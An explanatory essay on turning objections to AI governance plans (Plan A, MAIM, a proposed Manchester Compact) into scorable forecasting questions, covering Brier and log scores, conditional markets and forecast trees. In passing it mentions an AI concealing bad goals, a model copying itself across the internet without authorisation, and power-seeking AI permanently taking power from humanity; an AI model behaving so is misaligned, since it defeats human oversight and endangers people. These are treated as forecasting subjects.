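# Scoring Critiques of AI Governance Plans with Conditional Forecasts and Prediction Markets

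## Why objections to AI governance plans are hard to score

AI governance concerns what governments and companies should do about artificial intelligence, including which systems anyone may build, who inspects them, and what happens when somebody breaks the rules. Much of the field consists of published plans and objections to them. One way to judge an objection is to rewrite it as a forecasting question with a date and a checkable answer. The plan's defenders and critics each state a probability, and a formula scores them once the answer is known. Meteorologists have scored forecasts this way for more than seventy years, but they learn the next day whether it rained, while questions about governance plans can take much longer to resolve.

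Some parts of AI safety get the same quick feedback. A researcher who thinks a model's safeguards are weak can write a prompt meant to defeat them, send it and see from the reply whether the attack worked. Not all technical work can be tested this quickly. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that a capable AI with bad goals might conceal them until it was too late to act. For an objection to a governance plan, there may be no test until governments have tried the plan, which they will do at most once.

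### Three plans and an objection to each

Here, a plan is a published proposal for what governments or AI companies should do about advanced AI, including the steps it depends on. A critique is an objection that one of the plan's stated steps will not happen, will not work or will do harm.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000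 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project, which has its own plan, is sympathetic to a full halt but thinks it would be unstable over time and hard to win support for, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

AI Futures Project's alternative is *AI 2040* (2026), known as Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish how they train their models, governments monitor the large data centres, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes short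 of that destruction, so governments would hesitate to sign. When the scenario's Chinese and American regulators disagree about a risky training method, the two presidents just bargain and threaten. A reply from the plan's side was that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo, and that anyone with a better procedure should propose it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a very different plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. This only works if rivals can see the attempt coming, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that they often will not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder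 to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less hardware than they expected. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or it might attack an ordinary cloud-computing project by mistake. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered MAIM's critics the following month.

### The missing ground truth

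Each side in these disputes proposes a causal mechanism but has no observed result to support it. Questions of strategy mostly lack what statisticians call "ground truth", the known correct answer against which they check an estimate, and that answer does not always become available with time.

If governments sign Plan A and a catastrophe follows, critics will feel vindicated, but supporters can reply that every alternative would have ended worse, and nobody can rerun history to check. Kokotajlo already takes this position. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan in force, and still prefers it to the alternatives. If governments never sign, a critic who said the deal would fall apart never learns whether it would have. Governments may also adopt something that only resembles the plan, and if it fails, the two sides can argue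 about whether it was really the plan that failed. Plan A itself predicts that reality will diverge from what it describes.

Forecasters usually approach a hard question by starting with a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. Convergence Analysis, a research group, observes that the arrival of transformative AI has no base rate, because nobody can count how many earlier worlds came through it safely. It also cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters narrowly beat chance, and a later one, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which subject experts debated "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions. The 2019 tournament is a poor guide to how well people or machines forecast AI now. The later one is more informative because it tested whether argument could resolve disagreement. Although the organisers rewarded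 participants for persuading one another, and the two groups exchanged millions of words over several months, their estimates of AI risk did not converge.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in published exchanges. Séb Krier claims that the deal would turn the AI race into a more dangerous contest between states. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that the race would become easier to manage, because governments would by then have the machinery to slow down. Neither claim includes a probability or a date, so no later event will clearly support one over the other.

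### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a question that will resolve yes or no. Resolution means settling the question under rules written beforehand. Call the stated probability p, and let x be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − x)²

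Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = ln p if yes, ln (1 − p) if no

Here too the best possible score is zero, and worse forecasts earn larger negative numbers.

In a hypothetical example, a supporter of a proposed international compact on AI gives one of its steps an 80% chance of happening by a fixed date, and a critic gives it 30%.

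| | Supporter (80%) | Critic (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Brier score if no | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic score if yes | −0.22 | −1.20 |
| Logarithmic score if no | −1.61 | −0.36 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules rank the critics in the same order, but the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme overconfidence much more. If the step happens, a critic who had given it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who had given it 0.1% gets nearly the same score, 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a critic who had given the step a probability of zero would get minus infinity. This difference matters a good deal for objections about rare disasters, since the whole dispute may lie between 1% and 0.1%.

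Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their real probability. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second term penalizes any gap between belief and statement, and is zero only when p equals q. A critic who believes 60% but announces 90% therefore raises their expected score from 0.24 to 0.33, and higher scores are worse. Other plausible rules can reward exaggeration. If the score were the absolute difference between p and x, the same critic would have an expected score of 0.48 by saying 60% but only 0.40 by saying 100%.

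However, a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgement. An event with a 30% probability happens three times in ten, and a forecaster who said 30% was not wrong when it does. Average scores begin to separate judgement from luck only over many questions.

### Reading a price as a probability

In a prediction market, people usually trade a contract that pays $1 if a question resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no. Suppose the contract costs 35 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is 50% expects an average payout of 50 cents, so they buy. A trader who thinks it is 20% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and if the price settles at 35 cents, people read it as a probability of 35%.

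Reading a market price as a probability is an approximation. A price weights opinions by the money behind them, so it need not equal what the average trader believes, and some people buy a contract as insurance against an event they think unlikely. Few traders will tie up money for ten years to correct a modest error, because at 4% interest a dollar that arrives then is worth about 68 cents today. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, the price may reflect only the last trader's opinion, although a program called a market maker can at least keep a price on offer.

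### Conditional forecasts and called-off bets

Most critiques of a plan concern what would happen if somebody adopted it. They call for a conditional forecast: the probability of an outcome given that some other event, the condition, happens. Writing A for the condition and B for the outcome,

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Rodriguez and Cox report a probability of 5 to 20% that Plan A, or something like it, happens. Kokotajlo puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% if it does. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.75% to 3% that the world gets both the plan and the catastrophe. This figure is low mainly because the deal probably never happens, so it doesn't show that the plan is safe. A critic who thinks Beijing will refuse to sign disputes the first estimate, and a critic who thinks the deal would fail even if signed disputes the second, but both may say that Plan A "won't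 work".

In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone on the plan's side gave two more estimates, again assuming the deal happens. They put the chance of a secret project reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance of the deal dissolving or badly degrading by then at about 50%. The second estimate makes it harder for the group to object that a full shutdown would be unstable. Comparing the stability of the two would require a similar estimate for the shutdown.

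Conditional forecasts can also form a chain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks MAIM into three claims. China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%); given that, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%); and given both, the United States will back down (60%). The product is about 25%. Multiplying the figures is valid even if the claims depend on one another, because each figure already assumes the claims before it. The chain also shows which figure a critique would change. If China fails to notice American progress, the first figure falls. Delaney lists the absence of clear red lines as a reason to lower the second. The other half of the observability objection, that China might attack a harmless project, does not affect the product, because the chain includes whether sabotage slows American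 AI but not whether China had good reason for it.

Traders can make conditional forecasts by means of a called-off bet, in which everyone gets their stake back if the condition fails. A contract might pay $1 if a US–China deal breaks down by 2040, with a full refund if the two countries never sign one. The market then annuls the bet, that is, cancels it without a gain or a loss. For a buyer who pays c, the expected profit is

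P(A) × [P(B given A) − c]

This is zero exactly when c equals the conditional probability, so the market's price can serve as an estimate of it. But the expected profit is also proportional to P(A), so traders have little to gain when a deal is unlikely. With a 10% chance of a deal, a trader who values the contract at 70 cents and buys it at 50 expects to earn 2 cents, and nine times in ten will just get the money back. A conditional probability also may not show what the plan would cause, since governments may sign such a deal only when circumstances are already unusually good or bad.

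### What a forecast can add to an argument

Forecasting makes people commit to a view before the event and leaves a record of it. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, according to Lawfare. Readers can learn from a change like this only if they know both numbers and their dates. Probabilities also show how much two people disagree. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a supporter of the plan guessed that the two sides had no massive disagreement about whether China would catch up in AI, and the critic agreed. If both had given probabilities, they could have compared them instead of guessing. A record also lets readers compare critics with one another. "China would never do it" is among the ten most common complaints about Plan A that Mowshowitz collected, but the people who make it may mean any probability from 0.1%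 to 30%.

Some objections need no forecast. Readers can check whether Plan A contains a procedure for settling disputes, and a forecast is needed only if the critic adds that the lack of one will put governments off signing. Other objections are partly or wholly about values. Delaney observes that reasonable people differ over how bad a nuclear war would be compared with other outcomes, and over how much they would mind sharing the future with China, and that these differences can decide whether someone wants MAIM to succeed. The worry about surveillance under Plan A involves both a forecast and a value judgment. Forecasters can estimate how likely governments would be to drop the plan's privacy protections once they had access to the data centres, but forecasting can't settle how much privacy people ought to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe.

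## Turning an objection into a question that can be settled

Once readers have checked what they can in the plan's text and set aside disagreements about values, the rest of an objection is a claim about events. Turning that claim into a forecasting question takes five steps.

1. Find the step of the plan that the objection attacks. If it attacks several, write several questions.
2. Restate the objection in plain terms, show it to the critic, and revise it until the critic accepts the wording.
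3. Ask what people would see by a given date if the objection were right, and what they would see if it were wrong.
4. Write the resolution rules: what counts, which source decides, when the question closes and what would annul it.
5. Record both parties' probabilities, with the date and a sentence or two of reasoning, before any result comes in.

The critic's approval of the question matters because a supporter who writes it alone will tend to choose a version of the objection that is easy to refute. When the answer arrives, the critic will say, perhaps rightly, that the question didn't test their objection. One safeguard is to ask the critic early on which answer would count against them. If they can't name one, the objection isn't ready for a forecast.

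### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wanted the G20 to reach an accord on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He called it the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027 (date from IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

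10 Downing Street's press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Finally, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

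The compact has no text yet. Few people know what form it will take, and Burnham would need both the United States and China to approve it, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek news site Enikos summarised in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

In an invented example, a critic calls the compact toothless. All the probabilities given for this objection below are also invented. "Toothless" could mean several things, so the supporter offers a restatement: governments will sign the compact and then carry on as before. The critic says this is too generous, because the United States and China won't both sign. After another round, they agree to state the objection as two claims: the United States and China will not both endorse a compact, and if they do, they will still keep AI incidents at their own companies from the public.

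The second sentence goes beyond what Burnham proposed. Downing Street's guardrail makes developers responsible for reporting incidents, and the press release does not mention reports by governments. The example therefore assumes that, under the compact, each government would publish what its developers tell it. This is a natural way to inform the public, but the eventual text might use another, and the supporter has to allow for that when choosing a probability.

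### Four kinds of objection

Most objections to a plan's steps are one of four kinds, and each needs a different form of question. The examples in the table are invented.

| Objection | Form of question | Example for the compact |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will adopt the step | Will a named body take an official action by a given date? | Will the United States and China both endorse a compact text by 31 December 2027? |
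| The step will not work | If the step happens, will its intended effect appear by a given date? | If both endorse it, will each publish an AI incident report under it within twelve months? |
| The step will do harm | Will a particular harm occur by a given date if the step happens, and will it occur if the step does not? | Will the five largest developers publish fewer accounts of their own safety failures in 2028 than in 2026, with the compact and without it? |
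| The step rests on a false assumption | Is the assumption true now, or will it hold in a test by a given date? | By 30 June 2027, will a leading developer confirm a serious incident that outsiders found and it had missed? |

Questions about adoption are the easiest to write, because governments usually leave a public record of what they adopt. A good model is a question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI systems or their development before 2026?* It could resolve yes only if both chambers of Congress passed a bill. The background notes also explained why two bills that a hopeful forecaster might have counted, one on AI-generated intimate images and one on a national research resource, did not directly regulate AI systems.

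An objection that a step won't work needs a conditional question, since nobody can observe the effect of a step that never happened. *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024) is an example from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on public questions. Twenty-seven forecasters gave a combined estimate of 71% that, if a Chinese firm has trained a frontier model before 2027, a Chinese frontier model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. The best outcome to ask about is usually the first effect that the step should have. The compact is ultimately for keeping AI under human control, but a question about that might take decades to resolve, and by then many other things would have affected the answer.

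Objections about harm need two conditional questions, one with the compact and one without it, because the harm might happen anyway. Suppose a critic argues that compulsory reporting would make companies more secretive about everything they don't have to report. If the critic gives a 50% chance of fewer published accounts with the compact and a 45% chance without it, the objection amounts to a difference of five percentage points. As with any conditional estimate, that difference is not necessarily the compact's effect.

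If the critic attacks an assumption, forecasters may not have to wait for anyone to adopt the plan. MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, assumes that states can see a rival's breakthrough coming. One could ask whether a named research group's estimate of the computing power behind the next leading Chinese model will come within a factor of three of the figure the developer later publishes. The answer might arrive within months, though it would be imperfect evidence because intelligence agencies know things that outside researchers don't. If the developer never publishes a figure, the rules should annul the question.

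Some complaints, such as the one that Plan A has no way to settle disputes, combine an objection about whether a step will be adopted with one about whether it will work. Each objection needs its own question.

### The two questions in full

The supporter and the critic of the compact might agree on these rules:

> **Question 1.** Will the United States and China both endorse the text of the Manchester Compact by 31 December 2027?
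>
> The text is whatever the British government publishes as the compact, even under another title. A country endorses it by signing it, joining a G20 declaration that endorses or adopts it, or issuing a written endorsement from its head of state or foreign ministry. An endorsement with reservations counts, but a declaration that only "notes" or "welcomes" the text does not. If no text appears by the deadline, the answer is no.

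> **Question 2.** If the answer to question 1 is yes, will the American and Chinese governments each publish an AI incident report under the compact within twelve months of the later endorsement?
>
> A report must come from a national government, cite the compact, and describe at least one incident involving an AI system from a developer in that country. Confidential reports to other governments and reports that companies publish on their own do not count. If only one of the two governments publishes a report, the answer is no. If the answer to question 1 is no, question 2 is void.

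Each rule prevents a possible dispute. Diplomats can "note" a text without accepting it, so without the rule on verbs the parties could read the same declaration in opposite ways. The deadline falls about a month after the summit, which allows for a government that endorses late. Manifold (2026), a site where people trade with play money, has a real question with the same deadline, on whether the American and Chinese governments will jointly commit to a shared technical benchmark for AI safety. That commitment would be harder to achieve than the endorsement in question 1 in at least one respect, since two governments can endorse a compact without agreeing on how to test anything.

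Even with careful rules, the question doesn't match the objection exactly. Either government could satisfy question 2 by reporting a trivial fault. The critic might want to count only serious incidents, but both countries may not have one within twelve months, and even an honest government can't report an incident that didn't happen. The parties in the example agree to count minor incidents. A yes would then be fairly weak evidence that reporting works, while a no would support the critic more strongly, because publishing one minor incident is easy.

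A no on question 1 would also leave open whether the supporter was wrong. Enikos relates that one senior figure told Politico that Britain needed to build something close to a coalition of the willing. If twenty countries signed without China, the supporter could reasonably call that a success. The parties should therefore decide beforehand whether the supporter is defending any compact or only one that includes both leading AI powers, and here they choose the latter.

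They then record these invented probabilities:

| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: both countries endorse a text | 40% | 10% |
| Question 2: each publishes a report, if both endorse | 60% | 15% |
| Both countries endorse and both publish | 24% | 1.5% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. The parties differ by a factor of four on each question, and therefore by a factor of sixteen on the probability of the whole sequence. The supporter also thinks question 1 will probably resolve no, which readers would not have guessed from the word "supporter". This forecast is consistent with defending the plan, since a 40% chance may well be worth a year of diplomacy.

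Both parties should write down their estimates on the same day. Downing Street expects Britain's AI Security Institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and a party that waited to see them before making its estimate would have an advantage. Either party can revise an estimate later, as long as the record keeps the old estimate next to the new one.

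### Question sets built on scenarios

Forecasters have already written questions around longer descriptions of the future. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI agents beginning to automate AI research in 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion and an arms race between the United States and China. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus series on the scenario's milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the two countries and government oversight. Kokotajlo and his co-authors advised on the questions, and Metaculus invited readers to suggest more. That invitation matters because critics may doubt different milestones from the ones a scenario's writers care about.

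Traders have also turned claims from *AI 2027* into markets of their own. In March 2026, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had these prices:

| Prediction | Price |
|---|---|
| "OpenBrain" has annual revenue of $45 billion in 2026 | 70% |
| The mainstream narrative about AI shifts | 62% |
| AIs can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | 48% |
| A public model trained with 10²⁷ operations exists by the end of 2025 | 28% |
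| The Chinese Communist Party nationalises AI research | 9% |

Several of these would be hard to settle. OpenBrain is the scenario's fictional company, so somebody must decide which real company it stands for, and whether revenue means a year's sales or the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Those two figures can differ widely when a company is growing fast. The market's definition of the narrative shift is that people stop thinking the hype may blow over and start thinking AI is the next big thing, but no source could settle when that has happened. The deadline for the 10²⁷ model had passed two months earlier, yet the item still traded at 28%, perhaps because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

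Manifold's market *Will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?* changed its meaning after it opened. In April 2025 its creator explained that an AI would have to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including system design and monitoring but excluding work specific to AI research. A trader who had bet with programming competitions in mind now held a bet on something much harder.

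The forecasts that accompanied the scenario had a firmer definition. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could run on 5% of its computing budget, with thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers. In 2025, two forecasters on the scenario's side gave median dates of 2028 and 2030. The forecasting company FutureSearch had helped write the timeline forecast, but its median was 2033, for reasons Schwarz explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Since they were all forecasting the same milestone, the gap of three to five years reflects a disagreement about AI progress rather than about what the term means. Outsiders might still struggle to tell when the milestone had been reached, because they can't see what a company could run on 5% of its computing budget.

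In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on emerging technologies, applied the same approach to futures it considered desirable. Its *AI Pathways* consists of two scenarios. In one, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from controllable tools with little ability to act on their own. In the other, which the institute calls d/acc, decentralised groups develop technology with an emphasis on defence. Metaculus published questions on milestones in both scenarios, and the institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on them. The contest ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open for forecasts until 2030. Judges could assess the comments straight away, but they might have had to wait years to award a prize for accuracy.

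Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents these scenarios as starting points for critique, not as predictions, so a missed milestone would not refute them. It would show only that events had gone differently. To test an objection, someone would still have to connect the milestone to a claim that a named critic accepts, for instance that tool-like AI will lose out commercially to systems that act on their own.

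Questions can also be written without a scenario. In 2023 the consultancy Arb Research compiled *AI safety forecasting questions* for the funder Open Philanthropy. It labelled some questions as fit for tournaments and others as probably impossible to resolve, though it admitted that the boundary was fairly arbitrary. Metaculus later developed some of the questions into a live series. One question was how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power would be to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. Forecasters could assume a typical amount of safety work and regulation, but each may imagine a different typical world. Averaging over all possible worlds makes the question clearer but harder to think about. Conditional questions about governance plans have the same problem. "If governments adopt the plan" could mean a well-funded treaty to one forecaster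 and a vague declaration to another, so question 1 defines what counts as an endorsement.

### When the wording decides the answer

Small differences in a question's wording can greatly change a forecaster's estimate. The yearly forecasting contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten runs with Metaculus included a 2026 question about AI-generated songs. Before reading the rules, one reader wondered whether a song would count if humans had edited the words or only used AI to make the backing tracks. The reader's estimate ranged from 80% to 5% depending on the answer. Traders on Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030* had to ask whether marches in several cities would count together, and whose estimate of the crowd would decide. Manifold's *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?* had a minimum of 10,000 people, a list of countries and a requirement that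 opposition to AI be the main purpose, and it resolved no.

A harder case from the same 2026 contest was whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order that year. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces the rules. A new law or order counts only if it introduces at least one safety requirement for a private company that develops or deploys AI, such as mandatory evaluations, incident reporting or limits on deployment. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capability, or because it is a general-purpose model, and not because of a specific use.

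On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

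The order alone doesn't meet the contest's rules, which call for a requirement. It was an executive order and arrived in time, but its framework is voluntary. It arguably also falls short because the National Security Agency decides which models are covered by testing their cyber capabilities, which may not be the same as general capability. On 26 July, more than seven weeks after the signing, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was still open, with a combined forecast of 21% from 820 forecasters. One factor listed as lowering the probability was that the order had been "watered down".

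One Manifold trader anticipated most of this but still misjudged the question. In May, after reports that the White House was considering a system to vet new models before release, the trader used an AI model to reconsider an old estimate of 12% and raised it to 45%, reasoning that an order creating such a system would qualify. The trader also listed events that would lower the estimate, such as the White House shelving the idea, but did not include an order that made the vetting voluntary.

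Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework was voluntary in name only, and notes that the administration reportedly finalised it in early August without publishing it. If companies can't refuse in practice, a forecaster might say that a requirement exists. But the contest's rules don't cover informal pressure, and whoever resolves the question has little evidence to use because the framework is unpublished.

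In June the government also forced an Anthropic model off the market. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it used export control laws for a purpose they were never designed for. This was far more coercive than the executive order, but an agency's use of an existing law is neither a new law nor an executive order. Suppose a critic had predicted that this administration would never hold back a leading AI model, and had used the contest question to test that prediction. If the question resolved no, the critic would get a good score even though the prediction was false.

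Other questions on the same subject use different criteria. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) refers to a question about mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029, for which a regulation would count as well as a law or executive order. On a Manifold market about Congress overriding state AI laws, the creator had to clarify that an executive order would not count. Another Manifold market, on compulsory licensing or vetting of the most capable models, excluded executive orders from the start. One trader there put the chance at 15 to 18% when the price was about 35%, mainly because the exclusions covered the events most likely to happen. Quoting one of these figures as "the chance of US AI regulation" leaves out which actions count, and that is most of what the figure means.

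Testing the rules on near misses is an easy way to catch such problems. Before giving probabilities, the supporter and critic each write down a few events that would almost count, and separately decide how the rules would resolve them. For the compact, China might join the G20 declaration and announce the next day that it does not consider itself bound. The United States might endorse the text but leave out the section on incidents. Under the rules above, both would probably count as endorsements with reservations. If the critic finds that unacceptable, the parties need to rewrite question 1 before they assign it a probability.

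## Choosing the questions that matter most with forecast trees

The supporter and the critic of the Manchester Compact have two questions with clear rules, but neither is about whether the compact would achieve its purpose. Both concern events in 2027 and 2028, and Britain wants the compact to keep AI under human control for much longer than that. A forecast tree connects near-term events to a distant outcome. Each branch is one possible sequence of answers and ends with the probability of the distant outcome given those answers. The tree also helps the supporter and the critic decide which questions to spend time on. They could easily write fifty about the compact, but the answers to most would barely help them predict whether it will work.

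### Multiplying along branches and adding across them

The parties first need to agree on a distant outcome. Suppose they count the compact's aim as met if, in 2035, a panel of experts they both trust judges that governments can detect a dangerous AI system and stop it in time. The supporter then estimates the chance that the aim will be met for each possible result of questions 1 and 2. These estimates are invented, like the earlier ones.

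| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance that the aim is met, given the branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries endorse, and both publish reports | 24% | 60% | 14.4% |
| Both endorse, but at least one doesn't publish | 16% | 30% | 4.8% |
| They don't both endorse | 60% | 18% | 10.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

Probabilities multiply along a branch. On the first branch, the supporter gives a 24% chance that both countries endorse and publish, and a 60% chance that the aim is met if they do, so the chance of both is 14.4%. Adding the products for all the branches gives the supporter's overall forecast of 30%. This works only if the branches don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen.

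The sum is a useful check, because people often give conditional forecasts that contradict their overall forecast. Someone might put the chance of success at 10%, the chance of a helpful treaty at 30%, and the chance of success given the treaty at 50%. The treaty branch alone then contributes 15%, more than the 10% given for success overall. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced forecasters often made this mistake at first, so the survey checked each answer and asked for a revision when the numbers were inconsistent.

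The number of branches in a tree also grows quickly. Four yes-or-no questions can produce sixteen branches, and ten can produce 1,024. Few people can give a considered estimate for each of a thousand branches, so a tree that people will fill in can have perhaps two to four questions.

### The trouble with long chains

Many arguments about AI, like Delaney's about MAIM, follow only one branch. If the supporter had done this with the first row of the table, they would have gotten 14.4%, less than half the full total, because that figure leaves out the chance that governments learn to control AI without the compact.

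The best-known chain of this kind is Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It has six premises, each conditional on those before it. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, collected their estimates for the premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares the medians from May 2023 with his original figures.

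| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe systems do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from humanity | 40% | 5% |
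| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The breakdown shows where the two sides differ, which the overall estimates don't. On the first three premises, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith: the product of their probabilities was 42%, against his 21%. But they were much more optimistic about what happens after somebody builds an unsafe system, especially about whether it could take power permanently. The two sides also disagree on the last premise, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of philosophy or ethics, so forecasting skill is little help with it.

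But the superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians. Part of the gap may come from taking medians before multiplying. For example, three forecasters might each judge two premises. One gives them 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The two methods differ by a factor of nine even though nobody has made an error. It is therefore safer to multiply each person's figures first and then combine the results.

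People may also misjudge the individual premises by forgetting to assume that the earlier ones are true or by avoiding probabilities near 100%. Some writers call this the multi-stage fallacy. If the right probability for each of six premises is 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 80% gets 26%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, gave six estimates that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%.

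A chain's conclusion can also depend on which result its author chose to break down. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith lists the steps to a catastrophe when one could equally list the steps to a world that is safe from one. Each added step makes the outcome at the end of the list look less likely. A critic of a governance plan can name ten things that must go right for the compact to work, give each a generous 90%, and conclude that it has a 35% chance. A supporter can make failure look just as unlikely by listing ten things that must all go wrong. Both should keep their chains short, state an overall probability before multiplying, and ask what other routes lead to the same result.

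### What an answer is worth

A good question for a tree has an answer that is hard to guess and that would change the forecast of the distant outcome. McCaslin and colleagues combine these two properties in a measure called value of information: how far the answer is expected to move that forecast. Let c be the chance of a yes, u the current probability of the distant outcome, and u₁ and u₀ its probability after a yes and after a no. The distance between a new probability p and the current one is

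D(p, u) = p ln (p/u) + (1 − p) ln ((1 − p)/(1 − u))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast doesn't move. The value of information is the average distance over the two answers:

Value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

This equals the improvement in logarithmic score that the forecaster expects on the distant question from learning the answer to the near one. The most anyone could learn is the distant outcome itself, which would be worth

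Maximum = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln (1 − u)

Dividing the value by the maximum gives the percentage of maximum value of information. At 0% the answer is useless, and at 100% it is as good as knowing the outcome.

To try this on the compact, we can combine questions 1 and 2 into a single question about whether both governments will endorse the text and publish reports under it. In the supporter's tree, the probability of a yes is 24%, and the chance that the aim is met is 60% after a yes and 20.5% after a no. We round these to 25%, 60% and 20% to simplify the arithmetic, which leaves the overall forecast at 30%.

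- After a yes: 0.6 ln (0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln (0.4/0.7) = 0.192
- After a no: 0.2 ln (0.2/0.3) + 0.8 ln (0.8/0.7) = 0.0257
- Value of information: 0.25 × 0.192 + 0.75 × 0.0257 = 0.0673
- Maximum: −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.611
- Percentage of maximum: 0.0673/0.611 = 11%

A yes could double the forecast, but the figure is only 11% because a no is three times as likely and moves the forecast by only ten points, and because after either answer the supporter still doesn't know whether the aim will be met. Compared with the results of the studies below, 11% is very high.

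The measure also gives low scores to questions about unlikely events, even those that would change the forecast a lot. If an event had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast from 30% to 90%, asking about it would score only 1.3% of the maximum. Question 1 alone scores about 8%, so the supporter would get most of the information by the end of 2027 and could then decide whether to wait another year for the rest.

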